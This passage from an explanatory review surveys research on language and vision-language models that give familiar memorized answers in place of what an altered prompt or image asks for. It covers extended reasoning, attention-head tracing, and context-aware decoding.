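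*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has a more serious selection problem. Each of its 1,145 requests contains something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The researchers kept a request only if a strong model had failed it, and they rewrote the ones that the model handled too easily. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail on ordinary requests, and the researchers say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. In a follow-up, they tested four models on cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. The models answered a direct question about the underlying fact correctly more than 90% of the time, so missing knowledge explains few of those failures.

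A collection of altered puzzles without matched controls can still show that a failure exists. If a model explains that it isn't raining when the text says it is, that one example proves this can happen. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the errors consistently match the original puzzles' solutions. But such a collection can't show how often the failure occurs in normal use, how much of it comes from familiarity, or whether a higher-scoring model paid more attention to the changed detail.

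## What extended reasoning fixes and what it does not

In a reasoning mode, a model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Working through an altered puzzle line by line gives the model more chances either to notice the changed detail or to drift back to the familiar solution, and experiments have found both effects.

### Replacing recall with a procedure

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) returned to shift ciphers, which GPT-4 had previously decoded poorly. They asked it to decode single seven-letter words using two prompts. The first gave only the task and a solved example. The second, a chain-of-thought prompt, worked through the example letter by letter (in rot-13, "fgnl" becomes s, t, a, y) and asked GPT-4 to use the same layout. GPT-4 scored zero on most of the 25 possible shifts with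 the first prompt, but averaged 32% with the second.

The benefit came from writing out the letters. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think about each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to roughly its level without any steps.

Still, 32% is low for a task within GPT-4's abilities. The model was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. With letters, accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, as it would if every extra place to count added some risk of error. Accuracy then jumped at 13, the most common cipher on the web, although 13 needs the most counting. Accuracy also depended on the answer. In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words, such as "shrines", and 26% of nonsense words, such as "xcbrouw".

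Familiar words can affect the answer even after the steps are finished. If the decoded letters are S, T, A and Z, the model only has to join them, but it may write "STAY". The researchers compared GPT-4's letters with its final word, using 100 words of each kind:

| Cipher and type of word | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
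| Rot-4, common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

In rot-4, GPT-4 decoded 21 nonsense words correctly letter by letter but then got 14 of them wrong in the final answer. With common words, departing from the decoded letters mostly helped, and in rot-13 it led to 55 correct answers despite errors in the letters. The counts don't show what GPT-4 wrote in the 14 cases. Some of those errors may have occurred because nonsense is harder to copy, not because GPT-4 was pulled towards a real word.

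OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train its o1 model to produce the reasoning steps that a prompt can only request. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the preview version of o1 on some of the tasks from their 2023 study and found that most of the difference in performance between the common and rare versions disappeared. The model joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time, whereas GPT-4 had nearly always failed with second letters. It also did about equally well on both versions of the other four tasks.

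A difference can be hard to see when scores are this close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the answer was likely text, but did better on rot-13 when the answer was unlikely. Across the cipher test, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

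OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version of the task than for the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three tasks, the token counts hardly differed. At least in some cases, o1 seems to have made up for having seen less of a task in training by reasoning for longer.

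Longer reasoning also helps with unusual number bases. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). The models usually did the calculation without checking it. Making the response begin with "Okay" led to longer reasoning with more checks and raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, the models reasoned at length by default, but shorter answers were more accurate.

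### Drifting back to a familiar solution

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one young pair of rabbits, and each mature pair produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Jang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the first pair is "permanently infertile", which means the number stays at one pair. A model without a reasoning mode gave this answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but rejected it as trivial, reinterpreted the condition as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

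The rabbits come from ReasoningTrap, the researchers' set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics, a language model proposed five changes to each of 220 competition-level problems. Automatic filtering and human review left 84 of the 1,100 results. The puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so they are less varied than 80 unrelated puzzles would be.

Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the failed reasoning:

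- Interpretation overload: the model rejects the plain reading, tries several others and may switch between them partway through. The rabbit answer fits this description.
- Input distrust: the model assumes that the prompt contains a typo or a translation error, as in the puzzle that said it was not the Tower of Hanoi.
- Partial attention to instructions: the model acts on one part of the prompt, usually the last or most noticeable part, and neglects the rest.

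To measure the drift, they split each response into paragraphs and compared every paragraph with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two texts match once software has turned them into lists of numbers. Then

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

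A 20-paragraph response with nine paragraphs closer to the original solution has a contamination ratio of 45%. Ratios up to about 40% did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply above that level. In reasoning models' failed attempts, contamination increased as the response went on. The measure is crude because a paragraph that recalls the original solution in order to reject it can also count as contaminated. This may partly explain why moderate ratios did little harm.

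The main score, p-pass@1, is the adjusted score described earlier, which leaves out attempts that missed the altered conditions (the "p" refers to perceiving them). Each model attempted each item 16 times:

| Without and with extended reasoning | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59.1 ± 7.8 | 56.0 ± 6.0 | 40.9 ± 4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 47.6 ± 5.9 | 39.1 ± 4.4 |
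| Qwen3-32B, off | 45.1 ± 7.0 | 50.5 ± 5.5 | 74.3 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, on | 33.3 ± 6.6 | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 38.3 ± 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, off | 46.2 ± 7.4 | 55.5 ± 5.7 | 74.2 ± 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, on | 24.1 ± 5.3 | 27.5 ± 4.7 | 38.5 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.7 ± 7.9 | 60.7 ± 6.3 | 66.2 ± 3.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 ± 8.2 | 48.6 ± 6.4 | 51.7 ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 58.6 ± 7.2 | 56.6 ± 5.6 | 70.1 ± 4.2 |
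| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 50.5 ± 7.5 | 56.4 ± 6.4 | 69.4 ± 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | 57.8 ± 7.9 | 41.5 ± 5.8 | 80.0 ± 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | 57.0 ± 8.0 | 40.4 ± 5.8 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |

QwQ-32B, the reasoning counterpart of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored about ten points lower on the altered AIME problems. But the error ranges overlap (42.4 to 56.0 for QwQ-32B and 51.3 to 66.9 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), as they do on the other two sets. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B gave more correct answers overall, 38.4% against 30.2%. Its reasoning reflected the altered conditions in 98% of attempts, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Comparing the two models therefore gives only weak evidence that reasoning causes override.

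The other pairs are stronger evidence. Reasoning lowered the adjusted score in all 18 comparisons in the table, and in seven of them the error ranges do not overlap. Five of the seven involve Qwen3, and the other two are DeepSeek and Claude on the puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have no single non-reasoning counterpart, so the researchers list both GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o beside them. Both o3-mini and o4-mini scored below those two models on every test except altered MATH500, where o3-mini scored higher than either.

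The adjustment probably favours models that reason less. A language model judged whether each attempt reflected the conditions by checking for steps that resembled the correct solution, but it was given only the first 15 paragraphs. Those may cover all of a short response, so a short wrong answer is more likely to be counted as a misreading and dropped from the score. Plain accuracy avoids this problem and still shows a large effect in some models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles fell from 67.7% to 37.2%.

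Some of the answer keys are also wrong. The paper prints six of the altered mathematics problems, and three have faulty answers:

- An equation with x² − 1 in the denominator has the solution x = 3, but the key also accepts x = −1, which would mean dividing by zero.
- Another problem uses each of the digits 1 to 9 once, and the key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction. But (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84 and meets all the conditions.
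- A third asks for the least value of a sum that can come as close as you like to about 23.9 without reaching it, so there is no least value.

A model that reasons carefully could lose marks on such items. Six problems are too few to estimate the error rate, but the small differences on the mathematics sets deserve little weight. The two largest gaps in the table are on the puzzles, which have more obvious answers.

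### Changing the amount of reasoning in one model

Separately trained models differ in more than how long they reason, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on caused no significant decline in any of 11 models in a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". Large declines appeared only between separately trained chat and reasoning models. The Qwen3, Gemini and Claude rows above avoid this problem because each pair of scores comes from the same model.

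However, a model can still reason with thinking mode off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on unaltered AIME problems, where its responses averaged 4,062 tokens with the mode off and 11,394 with it on. According to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), the switch suppresses visible reasoning less well on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions, and a request to think step by step can bring the reasoning back. Jang and colleagues made that request of every model, so they compared long reasoning with short reasoning.

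They also tested length directly by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and making it answer:

| Token limit | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53.7% | 31.1% |
| 6,000 | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 39.8% | 57.6% |
| No added limit | 33.3% | 75.4% |

With less reasoning, the model did better on the altered problems and worse on the originals. A shorter reasoning limit is therefore a poor general remedy, since a user cannot know in advance which kind of problem the model will treat a question as. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, improved on altered problems with more reasoning. Its adjusted score on altered MATH500 was 39.1% at low effort, 51.8% at medium and 53.5% at high. The o4-mini results in the researchers' main comparison match the low setting, so they understate what the model could do.

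Gema and colleagues studied trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. They typically began by naming the paradox and then tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant puzzle sentences tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Irrelevant text should make a question harder, so the improvement suggests that the resemblance to a famous problem caused the errors.

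Reasoning has a smaller and more mixed effect on ordinary instructions that don't involve a well-known problem. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as "no commas". With reasoning on, the share of prompts for which the models followed every instruction fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for instructions that require counting or planning across the whole answer, and lowered it by 8.5 points for instructions about exact form.

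Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make the split suspect, but four Hunyuan models then showed the same pattern. Some of the loss came from longer final answers, which leave more room for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. These failures matter to users, but a stray comma is an error in carrying out an instruction and need not involve a competing familiar answer.

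Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached similar instructions to mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in only 50.7% of prompts. In the three models examined for length, compliance was worse when reasoning was longer. Harder problems could cause both the longer reasoning and the formatting failures. To rule that out, the researchers extended a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and its compliance fell steadily.

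Newer models also show no consistent benefit from extended reasoning on simple text operations. On character-level tasks, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example. For Gemma4-31B, turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference on four tasks that it could already do nearly perfectly.

### Hints and restatement

If a model wrongly suspects a typing error, the prompt can tell it that there is none. Jang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-32B with three hints based on the three patterns of failure. Each hint told the model that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions as given. These are the adjusted scores:

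| Prompt | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 33.3% | 75.4% | 34.6% | 88.0% |
| Hint 1 | 45.3% | 81.4% | 46.9% | 88.8% |
| Hint 2 | 38.2% | 76.3% | 42.1% | 88.5% |
| Hint 3 | 41.2% | 74.2% | 37.8% | 90.1% |

The best hint added about 12 points on both altered sets and did not lower scores on the originals. This suggests that the model failed some problems because it tried to correct a supposed mistake by the user. The model still failed more than half of the altered problems it had apparently understood. Faulty answer keys may account for some of those failures, but the hint clearly did not eliminate the difference in scores between the altered and original problems.

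Jang and colleagues also propose automatically restating the problem, but they report experiments only on hints and length limits. Fu and colleagues ran the nearest test of restatement, repeating the user's instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. With Qwen3-32B, full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while accuracy on the math problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder at that point can stop a model from forgetting a format, but it may come too late for an altered puzzle if the model has already written pages solving the original.

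### Why the results point in different directions

Longer reasoning can correct a bad first answer or spoil a good one. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in each paragraph a model on the right track has a 2% chance of drifting to the familiar solution, and a model on the wrong track has a 3% chance of noticing and returning. In the long run, the chance of being on the wrong track approaches

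drift ÷ (drift + recovery) = 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40%

whatever the starting point:

| On the wrong track at first | After 20 paragraphs | After 100 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 40% |
| 20% | 33% | 40% |

The same amount of reasoning helps in the first row and hurts in the second. Rare ciphers resemble the first row, because a quick answer is nearly always wrong and a reliable procedure is available. The infertile rabbits example resembles the second, because the quick answer is right and further reasoning mostly adds chances to replace it with a wrong one. In practice, accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

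The type of task probably also affects the rates of drift and recovery. In a cipher task, the model applies the shift to every letter, so it keeps using the unusual instruction. In an altered puzzle, the new condition may appear only once, among sentences that all match the original. A model can reason without drifting when the changed rule is short and applies at every step. In the soccer shootouts with inverted scoring, for example, neither reasoning model made a mistake when given no examples.

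Training also matters, but the evidence doesn't single out one method. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five models trained from it using different forms of reinforcement learning. All five solved fewer altered AIME problems than Qwen2.5-7B, but two solved more altered MATH500 problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, two reasoning models solved 34% and 38% of the altered AIME problems, compared with 25% for the ordinary version. In weak models, the gain from better mathematics may outweigh the loss from drift.

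The cipher study mainly concerns GPT-4 from 2023, the o1 results are from September 2024, and the ReasoningTrap results are from May 2025. The newest results are the least favorable to reasoning, so the dates do not fully explain the differences. Models of about the same age also differed widely within ReasoningTrap. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score on the puzzles fell by 36 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by less than one. Longer reasoning therefore does not always cause a large loss, but none of these studies shows how often the leading models of late 2026 still drift.

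## How memory and prompt compete inside a language model

A model generates each token of its reasoning and its answer in one pass through its network. If the model's weights are public, researchers can track a familiar answer and the requested one during that pass and see where one becomes more likely than the other.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer updates the stream in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

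stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token against the other. Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can work out how much each head or block added to a particular token's logit. They can also apply the final conversion after an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there, a method called the logit lens. The logit lens can be misleading in the earliest layers.

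### Tracing one redefined fact

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) and *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) present separately developed accounts in which recall from training competes with copying from the prompt.

A typical prompt from Ortu and colleagues is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact from training favours "Apple", while copying from the prompt favours "Google". They tested 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used only facts that the model completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement.

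In the early layers, the remembered answer builds up at the subject, "iPhone", where the first feed-forward block roughly doubles its average logit, from 0.9 to 1.93. The answer stated in the prompt is strongest at its own position, the word "Google" in the first sentence. Attention heads in later layers then bring both answers to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Both logits rise there from below 1 to around 15, and the stated answer pulls ahead after the fifth layer. It beat the remembered answer in 96% of the prompts. The model therefore builds up strong support for the remembered answer even when it gives the stated one.

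Four heads in layers 9 and 10 contribute heavily to the copied answer's lead. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, account for about 70% of the total effect against it. They mainly attend to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than raising the logit of "Apple". Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

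Yu and colleagues also tried making a model follow the prompt more often. Their prompts state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. When they paired every country with every wrong capital, Pythia-1.4b gave the capital it had learned in training 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the learned capital more often for countries that appear often in the training text. It was also less likely to answer with the prompt's capital when that was a frequently mentioned city, such as Beijing, than when it was an obscure one, such as Palikir.

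The researchers then searched the model's 384 heads for one that consistently favoured the remembered capital. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 86.2% and cut the share of remembered answers to 4%. The effect of country and city frequency also disappeared. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

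Most of these failures to follow the prompt are not clear overrides. The capitals prompts never ask the model to accept the false statement, so "Warsaw" is a defensible answer. "Redefine" is closer to an instruction but still vague.

### Do the heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

The two heads in GPT-2 could be lowering "Google" because it is false or because it is a repetition. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the true answer in the first sentence, so that both recall and copying favoured "Apple". Correct answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, mostly because it continued with "the" or "also". Strengthening the heads should have done no harm if they suppressed only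 falsehoods, so they seem to suppress copying in general. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described both GPT-2 heads this way, and found that one often compensates when researchers disable the other.

Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains the name of its maker. When the heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one, so weakening the copied false answer was often not enough to produce the true one.

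A head's effect also depends on the subject matter. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the prompt's answer for locations and the remembered answer for languages. Its average effect across all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. Yu and colleagues found that their memory head mainly promotes geographical words. When they applied the same change to facts from other fields, both remembered and prompted answers became rarer and invalid answers became more common. Simple interventions also fail because a single component can carry both remembered and prompted information, according to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). None of these studies found a head that works as a general switch between memory and the prompt.

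### Instructions not to use a word

In the iPhone prompts, recall and copying favour different words. But if a user asks a model to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris", the prompt contains the forbidden word, so copying could reinforce recall.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* studied such requests in a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 questions with one-word answers. The first version, from January 2026, contained several errors, and the revised version reports new runs of every experiment. Its measure of the prior, "semantic pressure", is the probability that the answer begins with the forbidden word when the prompt does not forbid it. Across 40,000 sampled answers, the chance of using the forbidden word fitted

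probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × pressure)

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. This gives 5% at zero pressure and 45% at a pressure of 1. The measured rates were 5% for pressures below 0.2 and 44% for pressures of at least 0.8, although individual questions varied widely. Even when the forbidden word was the model's strong default, the model avoided it slightly more often than not.

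For the high-pressure questions, the study compared cases in which the model's most likely answer avoided the word with cases in which it used it:

| Pressure of at least 0.8 | Word avoided (465 questions) | Word used (438 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the word's probability caused by the instruction | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Last feed-forward block's contribution to its logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Last attention block's contribution to its logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |

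Part of the difference in the first row is unavoidable, since a word the model used must have kept a fairly high probability. But without the instruction, the two groups looked almost the same inside the network. They separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

Telling a model not to use a word can make it more likely to use that word, and this often happened at low pressure. In the 62 failures with a pressure below 0.2, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.41.

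When answering, the model attended more to the forbidden word (such as "Paris") than to the negation ("Do not") in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Attention to these words at that moment therefore doesn't explain why some requests fail.

The study also ran a causal test on 250 questions. The model received the prompt with the prohibition, but at one layer its residual stream at the start of the answer was replaced with the stream from a run without the prohibition. Replacements in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In later layers, removing the instruction's effect raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed the prohibition, and lowered it by up to 0.15 in cases where it had not.

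The 0.38 comes from the last layer, where a replacement always reproduces the output of the run without the prohibition, so it is not evidence that the last layer is especially important. The instruction's effect reaches the answer position only in about the last third of the network. Replacing the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single attention block accounts for the whole effect.

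### A late correction to an ordinary sum

A model may also follow an unusual rule by adjusting the familiar answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. The expected answer is 7, the ordinary sum plus one. All six models they tested could learn this to some extent, and more examples helped.

Ye and colleagues traced the process in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They report that early layers compute the ordinary sum, so the model predicts 2 after "1+1=". The example then gives 3, and one group of attention heads detects the difference. At the final "=", a second group in later layers retrieves that difference and shifts the answer from 6 to 7. The researchers call this function induction because the heads infer an operation from the examples instead of copying a word.

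With 16 examples, Gemma-2 answered 86% of the questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the outputs the same heads gave during ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect. In this task, the model seems to compute the familiar answer first and then correct it, so it gives the familiar answer when the correction fails.

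The same six heads contribute to addition in base 8. One way to add in base 8 is to add in base 10 first and then correct the digits where necessary. The researchers tested 100 prompts for each of three kinds of sum, with 32 examples in each prompt:

| Example in base 8 | Sum in base 10 | Digits to correct | Correct answers | Base-10 sum left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | None | 93 | 93 |
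| 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Both | 16 | 68 |
| 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Last | 14 | 83 |

GPT-4's low scores in unusual bases did not show how many of its errors were base-10 sums. When the two bases gave different answers, most of Gemma-2's errors were base-10 sums. After the researchers disabled the six heads, Gemma-2 gave the base-10 sum in all 300 cases. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to add 2 but struggles to learn when to.

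However, the prompt conveyed the base-8 rule only through examples. Gemma-2 may have given the base-10 sum because it had not worked out the rule, so these errors don't meet the definition of override. The experiment also doesn't show whether Gemma-2 would use the same heads if given a written instruction to use base 8.

### From small models to frontier models

These studies mainly traced the internals of models with 117 million to 9 billion parameters. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the results only partly matched the earlier ones. Larger models again generally favoured memory more. The effect of country frequency was clear in 17 models but absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's training text is about 120 times as long as Pythia's, so these models may have learned even rarely mentioned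 countries well. The researchers also had to estimate frequencies from a general word list, which may not match Qwen3's unpublished training data.

Averaged over six kinds of fact, post-training made remembered answers 12.7 percentage points less common in Qwen3 but 20.9 points more common in the instruction-trained version of Ministral-3. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points. Researchers who identify attention heads using one wording may be describing only how the model handles that wording.

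Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found that across model families, the remembered and prompted answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. They did not look for the attention heads responsible.

The studies of small models make it plausible that recall and copying also compete in frontier models, which are larger and have had much more post-training. They don't establish which components are involved in frontier models, how often recall overrides the prompt, or whether adjusting a few heads would help without damaging other abilities. They also examine a single prediction, usually of one word, whereas a frontier model may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, in which it can restate the instruction or drift away from it. None of the experiments traced this process. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the tests on the strongest commercial models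 because the weights are not public.

### Strengthening the prompt during generation

Context-aware decoding increases the prompt's influence without requiring anyone to find the responsible heads. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it for cases in which a document or an instruction conflicts with what a model remembers. Before choosing each token, the model makes one prediction with the relevant text, the context, and one without it. The method then combines the two:

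adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the context − α × logit without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. In an example from Memo Trap, the task of giving a famous quote an unusual ending, the instruction asks for a quote that ends in "early", and the quote begins "Better late than". The context is the instruction. With invented logits and α = 1, the calculation for two candidate words is:

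| | "never" | "early" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the instruction | 12 | 11 |
| Logit without the instruction | 12 | 6 |
| Adjusted logit | 2 × 12 − 12 = 12 | 2 × 11 − 6 = 16 |

If these were the only two words, ordinary decoding would give "early" a probability of 27%, and the adjusted logits would give it 98%. The instruction had already raised the logit of "early" by 5, and the method adds another 5. If the instruction had changed neither logit, the method would change nothing. The formula also implies that if an instruction raises the logit of the wrong word, as some prohibitions do, the method will strengthen the mistake.

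On Memo Trap, Shi and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaMA-13B, which had only been pretrained, from 23.8% to 57.1%. They raised the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been instruction-tuned, from 82.0% to 88.7%.

The choice of comparison prompt affects how much the score improves. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six instruction-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, which averaged 66.0% on Memo Trap with ordinary decoding. Comparing a model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for a prompt that had no instruction, as context-aware decoding does, raised the average by 3.1 percentage points. Using a prompt that requested a different ending for the comparison instead raised it by 6.0 points. The second comparison changes only the requested ending, so it isolates the influence of the requested word.

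The same study tested context-aware decoding on questions about passages. The method raised the average score by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted the model's memory, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. It also turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones. For example, when a passage gave 1960 as a year in which the US hockey team won Olympic gold, the method changed Llama-3.1-8B's correct answer to "not provided". When a model has already memorized a fact, it assigns that fact a high probability with or without the passage, so the method gives the right answer little extra support and may promote a worse one.

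Lee, Park and Lim reduced this problem by making separate comparisons for the passage and for the instruction to use it. Their method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding needs about twice the computation of ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). A stricter instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge took much less computation, but added only 3.4 and 1.2 points on the two sets of contradictory passages.

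In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found worse side effects in four purely pretrained models. Even when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, context-aware decoding reduced Llama3-8B's exact-match accuracy from 59.5% to 21.75%. The formula applies to every token, including the one that ends the answer, so it can exaggerate a slight preference for stopping or continuing. Llama3-8B often gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. The scoring overstates the loss because it counts a correct answer with extra words as wrong.

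Context-aware decoding also makes models more likely to repeat false statements from the passage. When the passage was wrong and the model's memory was right, the four models gave the true answer in 1 to 5% of cases with ordinary decoding and in less than 1% with context-aware decoding. Jiang and colleagues raised this to 16 to 33% with a rule that moves the prediction back towards memory when the model is less confident with the passage than without it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a more limited safeguard, which can use the model's prediction without the passage when adding the passage hardly changes that prediction.

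These rules need access to the model's probabilities, so they don't work with services that return only text. They also use the passage's effect on the model's predictions, which doesn't show what the user wants. If the user asks for answers based on a fictional document, a rule that moves the prediction back towards memory could itself cause an override.

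## Reading altered pictures of familiar things

A vision language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. When asked to count the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog, it will often answer four. The request is ordinary, unlike a request to add in base 9, but the image conflicts with the model's prior, so the model does not follow the instruction to count.

Many of these models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. A projection layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question and generates an answer.

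The fifth leg can get lost at any of these stages. If the encoder or the projection layer drops it, the model has failed to perceive it. If it reaches the language model, that model has two sources for its answer, the image and what it learned in training, where nearly all dogs have four legs. The prior can override what the model has seen only in this second case.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

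VLMBias, the test set from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, covers seven domains. The researchers changed a small detail in each picture and asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%. To find out whether the errors followed the familiar pattern, the researchers defined

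bias rate = answers that match the familiar value ÷ all answers

The average bias rate was 75.70%. Accuracy varied widely between domains:

| Domain | What changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg on 23 birds and 68 mammals | 2.12% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or other elements of shoe and car logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
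| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
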